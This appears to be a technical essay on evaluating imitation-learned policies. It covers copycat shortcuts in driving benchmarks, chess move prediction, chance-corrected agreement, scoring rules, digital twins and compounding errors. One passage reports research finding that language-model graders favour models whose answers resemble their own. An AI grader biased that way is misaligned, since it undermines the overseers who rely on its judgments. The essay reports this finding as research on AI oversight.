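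The argument becomes an inequality if the copycat has an error of 1 at each changepoint and 0 elsewhere. Its average error is then the share of steps that are changepoints, ε, and training prefers it to the policy that would earn the most reward whenever

$$\text{prediction error of the best-performing policy} > \varepsilon.$$

If the demonstrator changes its action on 5% of steps, a policy that watches the traffic lights but mispredicts 6% of actions agrees with the demonstrator less often than a copycat that ignores the lights and repeats the previous action. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't fully rigorous, since some other policy might both drive well and predict better than the copycat.

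They tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, and scored changepoints separately from other frames. The policy with a history had lower error than a single-frame policy on ordinary frames but higher error at changepoints. They then trained a third policy with extra weight on changepoints, which substantially reduced the error there and raised it a little elsewhere. Because changepoints are rare, this policy's overall error was slightly higher than that of the unweighted policy with a history, even though it completed more test drives (43.4% against 33.0%).

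In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) change the network instead of the weights. The part that processes past frames learns to predict the difference between the current action and the previous one. This training does little to make it encode the previous action itself, but it can still pass on other information from the past.

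The problem persisted four years later. *BPP* (2026), a paper on robot memory, notes that most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, because adding a history often makes them worse. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem a persistent hazard of imitation learning. It also describes a harder case, in which a network learns to correct an existing policy. The correct output is the human operator's action minus the existing policy's action, which is also an input. Copying that input reproduces part of the answer exactly, so training on more data cannot remove the shortcut.

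### Planning a drive without looking at the road

The best-known example comes from nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Researchers use it to test planners, which output the path a car should follow over the next three seconds. They usually score a planner by the average distance between its path and the human driver's.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network that took 21 numbers as input. These numbers gave the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network received no camera images, laser measurements or map. Its average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 metres for VAD, the most accurate perception-based planner in the comparison.

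The command gave the network some information about the future, because "turn left" meant that the car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. But VAD had the command too, and without it the small network's error was still only 0.35 metres. The small network's planned paths hit other road users slightly more often than VAD's, 0.19% of the time against 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases in 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their model an "impractical toy" and blame the benchmark.

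*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that even the past positions were unnecessary. A network given only the car's current motion and the command had an error of 0.35 metres. A rule that carries straight on at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, which was lower than the errors of VAD (1.25 metres) and another prominent planner, UniAD (1.03 metres), when neither had data on the car's own motion. The cars in nuScenes drive straight ahead 73.9% of the time, so continuing as before is usually close to what the driver did.

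Li and colleagues then altered VAD's inputs one at a time.

| Input to VAD | Average path error |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m |
| Reported speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Reported speed set to zero | 6.16 m |

Any planner that uses speed would plan a different path if given a false speed, so that reaction is not a fault in itself. The small reaction to blank images is more worrying, because the average error rose by only nine centimetres even though the part of VAD that detects objects failed completely. But blank images did raise the share of planned paths that hit other road users, from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share that crossed the edge of the road, from 2.5% to 3.7%.

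Li and colleagues added the road-edge measure to the benchmark. The rule of always driving straight did badly on it (8.6%), and UniAD with motion data did better than the network that had only motion data (1.6% against 2.9%). Li and colleagues also separated turns from straight driving. Adding map recognition to a simple planner raised its average path error from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but lowered its collision rate on turns from 2.25% to 0.78%. The average error did not show this benefit because only 13% of the test scenes involve turns.

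### How driving tests have changed

Researchers have since moved towards tests in which a planner is less likely to succeed by continuing as before. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, describe a test from the self-driving company Waymo that removes some of the other road users from a recorded scene. They also report a shift towards closed-loop simulators, where the planner's own choices determine what it meets next. Some, such as nuPlan and Waymax, use recordings of real traffic, while CARLA and MetaDrive can generate artificial sensor data.

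Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark that keeps the past fixed and changes the goal. They took 3,888 recorded scenes in which the car was moving and kept the first second of each. They added new destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lane or going straight, which brought the total to 9,096 scenarios. They tested a planner that was trained by imitation and that predicted six possible paths. When it followed the most probable path, it reached the destination in 51% of the original scenarios and 21% of the larger set, or about 1,980 and 1,870 successful drives. If the larger set includes the original destinations, as seems likely, the planner reached almost none of the new ones.

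That result is unsurprising, because a planner that always follows its most probable path does not use the destination. Zhou and colleagues therefore also let it choose whichever of its six paths ended nearest the goal, and its success rate on the larger set rose to 31%. The gap between 51% and 31% is fairer evidence that the planner depends on the usual continuation, though part of it may reflect harder manoeuvres. A version also trained with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, reached 50% of the destinations, so many of them were achievable. But it crashed or left the road in 49% of scenarios, compared with 25% for the imitator.

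### Checks for repetition

The easiest check is to score changepoints separately. The table below shows the results for Policies A and B, with the 1,000 decisions recorded as "on" or "off".

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.90 | about 0.90 |
| Changepoints matched | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| False switches at other steps | 0 of 950 | 30 of 950 |
| Skill against repeating the last action | 0 | 0 |

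The table needs both counts because a policy that switched at every step would match every changepoint. With more than two actions, a match at a changepoint also requires switching to the right action.

Evaluators sometimes count a policy's action as agreement if it matches the demonstrator's one step late. This is reasonable for a policy that responds to the situation slowly, but it also gives a perfect score to the policy that repeats the demonstrator's last action, since on a recording that policy is always exactly one step late. An evaluator who wants to allow for delay has to keep the policy from seeing the demonstrator's new action during the delay.

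When actions are continuous, almost every step differs a little from the last, so the evaluator needs another way to find the changepoints. Wen and colleagues (2021) train a small network on past actions alone and pick out the steps it predicts worst. They warn that this can also pick out steps where the recorded action is just noise, so an evaluator who uses the method should look at a sample of the selected steps.

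A second check uses the repeat-last-action policy as the baseline for the skill score. If a policy matches a share r of changepoints and switches falsely on a share f of the other steps, and has only two actions to choose from, then

$$\text{skill} = r - \frac{1-c}{c}\,f.$$

When 5% of steps are changepoints, skill equals r − 19f. Each percentage point of false switches therefore cancels 19 points of recall, which is why Policy B's skill is 0.

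For errors measured as distances, the equivalent is 1 minus the ratio of the policy's error to the baseline's. VAD's error of 0.37 metres gives a skill of 0.55 against driving straight on, but −0.06 against the network given only the car's motion and the command, which means VAD did slightly worse than that network.

The remaining check is to remove the history and score the policy again. If the policy does equally well without it, repetition cannot explain its agreement. If the score drops sharply, repetition may have produced the agreement, or the history may have contained information the policy needed. In CARLA, the single-frame policy completed 42.7% of drives when it knew the car's speed and 9.2% when it didn't. Without the speed reading, the policy with a history completed 25.7%, so the past frames helped in that case despite the copycat problem.

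Removing one input can also lead the policy to rely on another that carries the same information. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that when a drone controller was not given the last command it had sent, it used the drone's measured velocity as a shortcut instead. An evaluator should therefore also leave the history in place and blank out or replace the current observation, as Li and colleagues did with VAD. If the policy's choices hardly change, it was not using the current observation.

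### Matching because the action is good

A policy can pass all these checks and still agree with the demonstrator for a reason unrelated to imitation. If a chess player leaves a queen undefended, almost any competent opponent will take it, so two players who both take it need not have learned from each other.

Chess shows how much agreement shared competence can produce, because some strong engines have never trained on human games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested how often such engines chose the same move as the human player in online games. Stockfish, which searches ahead through possible moves, matched 33% to 41% of human moves, depending on how far ahead it searched and how good the players were. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46%. Maia, which uses a similar network to Leela's but trained on human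 games, reached 52.9%.

Kappa removes almost none of this agreement. Chess has thousands of possible moves and no single move makes up much of the record, so the chance term is tiny. If it were 1%, Leela's 46% agreement would give a kappa of 0.45.

Several details in the same study point to shared competence. Every model matched people more often when the best move was much better than the second best, and models tended to match more often when the human's move was good. Stockfish matched stronger players more often than weaker ones. The version of Maia trained on players rated around 1900 chose the same move as the strongest Leela in 63% of positions, which is more often than it matched the people it was built to imitate. However, Maia has one top move per position, while the people are many individuals.

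The models of 2026 predict human moves better, but engines still provide a high baseline. Siu and Istead compared several models, including their own, UniMaia, on four sets of human games. The Lc0 network in the table is a later version of Leela, used without search.

| Model | Trained on human games? | Agreement with human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Lc0 network | No | 41–43% |
| Maia | Yes | 50–51% |
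| Maia-2 | Yes | 52–53% |
| UniMaia | Yes | 55–57% |
| Allie | Yes | 56–57% |

Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, scored 57.1% on its main test. Dziwniel and Lu's model has since scored higher than Maia-3 on newer games.

Knowing which moves are good helps even more in predicting the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes Maia-3's sixteen most probable moves in each position and adds Stockfish's evaluation of each. For blitz players rated above 3000, agreement rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Across blitz and slightly slower games, the full system gained 1.5 percentage points for players rated 2800 to 2900, 4.3 points for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 7.3 points for those above 3000. Carlson trained matching versions with and without the engine's evaluations, and attributes the improvement to the evaluations rather than to extra data. He first removed accounts that were openly engines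 or that the site had flagged for breaking its rules, which had supplied between 76% and 98% of the data for players above 3000. If he had kept them, much of the apparent agreement with humans would have been agreement between engines.

A competent policy that never trained on the demonstrator is therefore a useful baseline. On games between players rated around 1900, Maia matched 52.9% of the players' moves and Leela matched 46.0%, which gives Maia a skill of 0.13 relative to Leela. The equal-weights policy in the ventilator study, which matched 99.6% of the doctors' ventilator settings, served as a similar baseline.

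Another test is whether the policy agrees best with the demonstrator it learned from. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine versions of Maia, each on players in a narrow range of ratings. Each version agreed most with players close to its own range, usually the next one up. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so its agreement was not specific to any of these groups. The test is harder to pass for individual players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training of Maia-2 on particular players' games improved average accuracy by only 0.5%, and argues that move accuracy is a limited way to judge a player's style.

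### Setting expected agreement from accuracy

Researchers who compare classifiers face the same difficulty, since two accurate systems agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020. It asks whether two systems are right and wrong on the same cases more often than their accuracies would predict. If the systems have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and make their errors independently, the expected share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong is

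$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Error consistency is (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the observed share. This is Cohen's kappa applied to a table of "right" and "wrong" instead of a table of actions.

The change matters a lot when both parties are usually right. Suppose two actions are right equally often, and two clinicians each choose the right one 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases. Ordinary kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64, which many readers would take as evidence that the clinicians decide in similar ways, but error consistency is 0.

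With more than two options, error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), corrects this and also uses the probabilities that models give to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two would pick the same option if each drew from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For questions with m options, expected agreement is

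$$\bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1},$$

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The second term assumes that each model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then rescales observed agreement in the same way as kappa.

Goel and colleagues used it to study language models that grade other models' answers. All nine graders gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' actual accuracy. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

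Neither measure can be used as is to score a learned policy against its demonstrator, because both require a standard for the right action in each state that is independent of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator's action counts as right by definition, the demonstrator's accuracy is 100%. Observed and expected agreement then both equal the policy's accuracy, and error consistency is 0 for every policy that makes a mistake. In chess, an engine can supply an independent standard, but in intensive care there is often nothing comparable.

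Neither formula allows for differences in difficulty between cases, either. Suppose two clinicians are always right on the easy 80% of cases and guess independently between two actions on the rest. Each is right 90% of the time, and they are both right or both wrong on 90% of cases. Their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44, although they share only the ability to handle easy cases.

Wrong actions are rarely equally tempting either. For each pair among 38 language models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses the wrong answers of the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If most models give the same wrong answer, sharing it counts less toward a pair's similarity. Applying this method to treatment decisions would require many clinicians or policies to judge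 the same patients. It would still only partly correct for difficulty, because it uses each model's overall error rate to estimate how often both are wrong. Tieman and Markou leave agents that act over many steps to future work.

Repetition would again be a problem with such agents. A clinician who leaves a patient on the wrong setting for six hours makes 36 errors in a record of ten-minute steps, and a policy that copies the last action makes nearly all the same errors. Scoring only the steps where the action changes, or counting each run of the same action once, would stop a single mistake from dominating the comparison.

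The published chess figures allow a rough test of CAPA on policies, with the first choice of the deepest-searching Stockfish counted as the right move. Players rated around 1900 chose that move 41% of the time, Maia 46% and Leela 47%. With about 30 legal moves in a position, expected agreement with the players is about 20% for either model. Maia actually agreed with them 52.9% of the time, which gives a CAPA of 0.41, and Leela agreed 46.0% of the time, which gives 0.32. Leela never trained on human games, so its score cannot come from imitation. So much shared competence remains in the score because Stockfish's first choice is often one of several good moves, and a player who rejects it does not choose at random from the other 29.

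## Find the upper limit: demonstrators who vary and steps with several good actions

A policy usually cannot reach 100% agreement, because people who face the same situation twice do not always do the same thing. A policy that agrees with its demonstrator 70% of the time might therefore have a lot left to learn or almost nothing, depending on how consistent the demonstrator is.

### The highest agreement a policy can expect

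Suppose that in state s the demonstrator picks action k with probability p_k(s) and the policy independently picks it with probability q_k(s). They agree with probability

$$\sum_k q_k(s)\, p_k(s).$$

As with base rates, this average can't exceed the largest of the demonstrator's probabilities. Over N held-out decisions, the upper limit on expected agreement is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k\, p_k(s_i),$$

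the average probability of the demonstrator's likeliest action. If a clinician is completely consistent in 800 of 1,000 situations and split 70/30 in the other 200, no policy can expect to agree on more than 800 + 140 = 940 decisions, or 94%.

The upper limit on agreement depends on which features the policy receives. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) defines "irreducible error" as the error that remains when the best possible rule predicts from a given set of measured features. A clinician who uses skin colour as a clinical sign may be perfectly consistent, but their actions will appear to vary if the policy receives only the vital signs.

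In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models predict the next click or search in real Amazon shopping sessions. The best model without special training matched the shopper on 11.86% of actions. The models read a simplified text version of each page, while the shoppers saw product photos and the layout, so some of the shortfall may come from information that no text-only model could have used.

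### Why agreement favours the less faithful copy

If the demonstrator chooses one action 70% of the time and another 30% of the time in a given state, a policy that always takes the likelier action agrees 70% of the time. A policy that faithfully copies the 70/30 split agrees only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, because it chooses independently of the demonstrator. Ranking the two policies by agreement therefore puts the less faithful one first.

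Kappa gives the same ranking. If the demonstrator favours one action 70/30 in half the states and the other action 70/30 in the rest, both actions have a base rate of 50% and chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then 0.40 for the policy that always takes the likelier action and 0.16 for the faithful copy. Many readers would take 0.40 for mediocre performance, but no policy can expect a higher kappa with this demonstrator.

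Scoring only each policy's most probable action gives a tie at 70%, since both policies put the likelier action first. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, argue from such ties that accuracy is a poor measure for language models that simulate people. They add that accuracy can rank a worse model above a perfect one when the recorded answer happens to be unlikely. The ties remain however large the test set is, but these reversals average out over many decisions, because a perfect model's top action is always the likeliest and no other model can expect to match the recorded answers more often.

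### The log score and the Brier score

To tell the two policies apart, an evaluator has to score their probabilities. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. The Brier score is the sum, over all actions, of the squared difference between the policy's probability for that action and 1 if the demonstrator took it or 0 if not. With these definitions, lower scores are better.

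The table shows the expected scores against the 70/30 demonstrator.

| Policy's probability for the likelier action | Agreement, if the policy draws its action | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% (faithful copy) | 58% | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.765 | 0.50 |
| 100% (always the likelier action) | 70% | infinite | 0.60 |

The faithful copy has the best log score and the best Brier score. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) defines as rules whose expected score is best only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The reason is easy to see for the Brier score, whose expected value is

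$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

The sum on the left is the demonstrator's variability, 0.42 here, which no policy can remove. The sum on the right is the penalty for wrong probabilities, which is 0 for the faithful copy and 0.18 for the policy that always takes the more likely action. Expected agreement has no such penalty. It rises linearly as the policy moves probability towards the more likely action, so it is always highest for a policy that takes that action every time.

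If the demonstrator even once takes an action to which the policy gave a probability of 0, the average log score is infinite. The Brier score never exceeds 2. Neither score can reach 0 when the demonstrator varies, so both need a baseline as much as the agreement rate does. Reporting either score next to accuracy lets readers see whether a policy that picks the right action also has realistic probabilities. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with the log score.

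Training on the log score doesn't guarantee realistic probabilities. Wang and colleagues point out that if every training situation occurs only once, a flexible enough model minimises its training loss by giving each recorded answer a probability of 1. They asked 193 people to distribute "probability balls" over the options of 100 survey questions to show how likely they were to give each answer, then trained models on each person's top option alone. With ordinary training, about 40% of the model's probability was on the wrong options. Pooling the answers of similar people reduced this to 27%. The test favours pooling somewhat, because labels that always record a person's top option don't show how that person's answers vary.

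### Asking the same person twice

The limit formula needs the demonstrator's probabilities, which nobody can observe directly. A hospital record rarely contains exactly the same situation twice, so researchers have to arrange repeats.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, and 404 people completed three to five sessions. On average, people gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. A policy that always gave each person's more common answer would therefore agree with them 80% to 94% of the time. These figures are slightly too high for people who vary a lot. Someone who answered a comparison six times by tossing a coin would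 give their more common answer 66% of the time on average, rather than 50%.

Some of the variation may have come from people changing their minds. In three of four tests on the least consistent group, models trained on one session made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. A policy that can follow such changes could exceed a limit that treats every change as random.

With only one repeat, the evaluator gets the retest rate, which is how often people match their own earlier answer. This is not the upper limit. A person who varies 70/30 is in the same position as the faithful copy and matches an earlier answer 58% of the time, while the best policy matches it 70% of the time. For yes-or-no questions with a retest rate of r, and independent answers on the two occasions, the limit lies between

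$$r \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2r-1}}{2}.$$

With a retest rate of 82%, the upper limit on agreement is between 82% and 90%. It is 82% if people are completely consistent on some questions and choose between two answers at random on the others, and 90% if they are equally inconsistent on all questions.

If repeats are impossible, other people can stand in for the demonstrator. In the 2022 paper *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, ten people compared the same pairs of sentences. Predicting each person's choices from the majority vote of the other nine gave a lower estimate of the limit, and predicting them from the majority vote of all ten gave an upper estimate. A hospital could ask several clinicians to review the same cases. This would give a limit for policies that don't know whose decision they are predicting, though a policy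 trained on one clinician's habits might exceed it.

### Digital twins and the 88% figure

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, used a repeated survey to judge "digital twins", language models given a large amount of information about one person to answer as that person would. They asked 2,058 people in the United States 500 questions over three waves, then repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth wave that began two weeks after the third. Each twin received its person's answers to the other questions and predicted the answers to these 88.

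For yes-or-no questions, accuracy is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For scales, it is 1 minus the difference between the answers divided by the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer of 6 instead of 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 59.17% |
| Digital twins | 71.72% |
| The same people, asked again | 81.72% |

Toubia and colleagues report that the twins reached 87.67% of the retest accuracy (dividing the two averages gives 87.76%). That sounds close to the limit, but random guessing reaches 72% by the same calculation. Subtracting the random baseline from both figures gives

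$$\frac{71.72 - 59.17}{81.72 - 59.17} = \frac{12.55}{22.55} = 55.7\%.$$

Fudenberg and colleagues call this ratio completeness, the share of the possible improvement over a naive rule that a model achieves. Even 55.7% is probably too high, because the retest rate understates the upper limit and uniform guessing is a weak baseline.

### High accuracy with low correlation

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 later studies of the same people, with 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article. It tests a stronger baseline, a language model given no information about the person. Besides accuracy, it reports the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers, calculated for each outcome and then averaged.

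| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model with no personal information achieved 88% of the full twins' gain in accuracy over random guessing. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts did not significantly change accuracy, although it raised the correlation.

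Accuracy measures how close each prediction is to that person's answer, while this correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also have twins who gave higher answers. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 7, two people answer 3, six answer 4 and two answer 5. A model that answers 4 for everybody has an accuracy of 93%, but its correlation counts as 0 because its answers don't differ between people. A model that answers two points too high for everybody has a perfect correlation and an accuracy of 67%.

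The twins were more like the model that answers 4 for everybody. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. For people's feeling of lacking control, one of the outcomes, replacing demographic facts with the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

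Inconsistent answers are unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.20. If each answer is a stable tendency plus independent noise, the highest correlation any prediction can reach is the square root of the retest correlation, which is the correlation between people's answers on two occasions. A limit of 0.20 would require a retest correlation of 0.04, meaning people's answers would be almost unrelated to their earlier ones.

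Newer models have produced broadly similar results on the original questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, report accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0% and correlations across people mostly below 0.30. Correlations across questions within one person were much higher, but a model can achieve those just by predicting high answers to the questions that get high answers from nearly everybody. Testing whether a policy has learned one clinician's style therefore requires comparing clinicians on the same cases.

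Training on behavioural data does help in other tests. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model that predicted individuals' behaviour across 29 domains with an average accuracy of 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general models. The room left for improvement depends on how consistently the same people would behave if they faced the same choices again.

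### Steps with several good actions

A clinician may vary between two treatments because they are equally good. But a clinician may also choose the same one every time out of habit, and then the record doesn't show that the other would have done as well. The log and Brier scores don't solve this problem, because they measure how well a policy predicts the clinician, not whether a different treatment chosen by the policy would have been worse.

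Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, train policies that recommend a set of actions instead of a single one. The evaluator chooses a margin, such as 5%, and the sets should be small enough that the expected return stays within that margin of the best possible, even if the clinician picks the worst recommended action at every step. A simpler rule, admitting any action that loses at most 5% when all later choices are optimal, could let the losses accumulate. Ten steps that each preserve 95% of the value together preserve only about 60%.

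Tang and colleagues applied the method to 20,940 patients with sepsis, using 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. With a 5% margin, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable action. In those states, a policy that recommends only the best action can differ from a clinician whose choice is almost as good. Compared with the optimal policy, allowing any acceptable action reduced value by about 3% in one estimate and 8% in another.

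Some of the sets contained both very high doses and no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that the patients in these cases were so ill that the choice made little difference to the outcome. However, their reward counted only survival, so two treatments with very different side effects could look equivalent. A set of accepted actions doesn't account for anything the reward leaves out. The test is also circular if the reward a value learner inferred is used to decide which of its own disagreements to excuse.

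Alternatively, people can list the acceptable actions. *OpenCUA* (2025) lists several valid actions for each step in a benchmark of 100 computer tasks, where earlier benchmarks credited only one. Lu and colleagues suggest partial credit for equivalent actions, such as two search queries with the same intent. Annotators should write the list before they see the policy's choices, because it is easy to justify an action the policy has already taken.

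### Wider acceptance raises chance agreement

Accepting more actions makes the test easier for trivial policies too. If c_k is the share of steps at which action k is acceptable, and q_k is again the share at which the policy chooses it, kappa's chance term becomes

$$P_e = \sum_k q_k\, c_k.$$

The c's add up to the average number of accepted actions per step. When every step has only one accepted action, they are the demonstrator's base rates and add up to 1. If three of 25 possible actions are accepted at each step, uniform guessing agrees 12% of the time instead of 4%.

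In the ventilator example, suppose a panel decides that either action was acceptable on 200 of the 1,000 decisions, including 190 where the clinician continued treatment and 10 where the clinician changed it. "Continue" is now acceptable on 960 decisions and "change" on 240. Policy B disagreed with the clinician on 50 decisions, and how much its score changes depends on how many of those are among the 200.

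| | One accepted action | Panel excuses 10 of B's disagreements | Panel excuses 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy B's agreement | 95.0% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Agreement from always continuing | 95.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Chance agreement for B | 89.6% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Chance-corrected score for B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The panel accepted both actions on a fifth of the decisions, so if B's disagreements are spread evenly, about ten of them should fall on those decisions. B's agreement then rises by a percentage point, but its corrected score doesn't change. The corrected score rises only if B disagrees with the clinician mainly where the panel thinks either choice is reasonable, as a competent policy should.

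For a policy that recommends sets, agreement means that the demonstrator's action is in the set. Chance agreement is then Σ p_k m_k, where p_k is the demonstrator's base rate for action k and m_k is the share of steps at which the policy's set includes it. A policy that recommends every action always agrees, so the evaluator has to report the average size of the sets. A suitable baseline always recommends the most common actions, in sets of the same size as the policy's. If the three most common of 25 dose combinations make up 60% of the record, a policy that recommends three combinations at each step has to include the clinician's choice more than 60% of the time to beat the baseline.

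## Run the policy and see whether agreement predicted its performance

Every score so far, including those that accept several actions, tests a policy only in situations that the demonstrator reached. When the policy runs on its own, it reaches others. If a driving policy steers slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the car closer to the kerb than the demonstrator ever drove. The direct test is a rollout, a run in which the policy's actions determine the situations it meets next. Rollouts are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so evaluators want to know how well agreement predicts their outcome.

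### How a 1% error rate can ruin a run

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much a small error rate can hurt a policy's performance. Suppose a run has T steps and the policy can lose at most 1 point on each. In the recorded situations, the policy disagrees with the demonstrator at step t with probability ε_t, and these probabilities average ε over the run.

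1. Until its first disagreement, the policy is in the same situations as the demonstrator. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
2. After that, the policy may be somewhere the demonstrator never went. In the worst case it loses a point on that step and on every later one, which is T − t + 1 points.
3. Multiplying the two and adding over all the steps gives

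$$\text{expected loss} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon T^2.$$

With 1% error and 100 steps, the limit is 0.01 × 100² = 100 points, which is everything the run can lose. A policy that is always wrong on the first step and right on the other 99 recorded steps has a 99% agreement rate, but it loses all 100 points if the first mistake can't be undone.

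Errors are usually more spread out. If the policy has the same chance ε of a first mistake at every step and never recovers, its expected loss is the sum of 1 − (1 − ε)^t over all steps t of the run. If it recovers at once, it loses only one point per mistake.

| Error rate | Steps | Loss if it recovers at once | Loss if it never recovers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
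| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 19 | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 114 | 200 (the whole run) |

At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling a run's length nearly quadruples the loss for a policy that never recovers from an error, but only doubles it for one that does. At 1%, the loss of the policy that never recovers grows more slowly, because a run that has already failed can't fail again.

The loss grows only in proportion to T if the policy makes few errors in the situations it reaches itself and no single error adds more than a fixed amount u to the loss, however long the run. The expected loss is then at most uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the policy's own situations. With u = 5, 1% error and 100 steps, the bound is 5 points.

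Recordings of good demonstrators rarely help with the first condition, because they contain few mistakes to recover from. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed DAgger, a training method that supplies the missing examples. It runs the learned policy, has the demonstrator label the situations it reached with the actions they would have taken, adds these labels to the training data, and repeats. An evaluator can likewise have the demonstrator label situations from a few rollouts. The resulting agreement rate covers situations the policy itself reaches, but measuring it still requires running the policy.

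### What each departure costs

The worst case treats every mistake as a disaster. An identity called the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, gives the exact loss instead. To find it, go through the situations that the learned policy reaches when it runs. At each step, ask how much return it would lose by taking its own action once and then letting the demonstrator finish the run. The total of these amounts, on average, is the difference in performance between the two:

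$$J(\pi_D) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\big[V_D(s_t) - Q_D(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big].$$

J is a policy's expected return. V_D(s) is the expected return from situation s if the demonstrator chooses every action, and Q_D(s, a) is the expected return from s if the first action is a and the demonstrator chooses every action after it. The notation s_t ~ π means the average is over the situations the learned policy reaches at step t.

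To see why, suppose the policy starts a run and the demonstrator finishes it. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected return by exactly one term of the sum. T such moves turn a run entirely by the demonstrator into one entirely by the policy.

Unlike the sum in the lemma, the disagreement rate on a recording averages over the demonstrator's situations and counts every departure as 1, regardless of its effect on performance. Some departures have no effect, and some improve on the demonstrator's performance, which makes their terms in the lemma negative.

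The ventilator example from the first section shows both differences. Its reward subtracts 1 point for each hour on the ventilator, adds 10 for a successful removal and subtracts 10 for a failed one, here without discounting. Suppose a clinician continues ventilation at 99 hourly decisions and successfully removes the ventilator at the hundredth. Each policy below disagrees with the clinician exactly once on this record.

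| What the policy does | Agreement | Departures when it runs | Cost of each | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the ventilator an hour late | 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removes it once too early, so the patient goes back on for the rest of the 99 hours | 99% | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Never removes it, until a doctor steps in 50 hours later | 99% | 50 | 1 | 50 |

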